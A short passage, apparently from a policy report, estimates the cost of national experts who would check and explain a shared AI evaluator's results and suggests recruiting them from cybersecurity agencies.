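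National governments would still need some experts to handle secrets, question the shared evaluator's results and explain them to ministers. At the low case's salaries, five such specialists in each of ten countries would cost about €8 million a year in total. Governments and the evaluator would be recruiting from the same small pool, so governments should start with existing staff at their cybersecurity agencies and train them at the evaluator.
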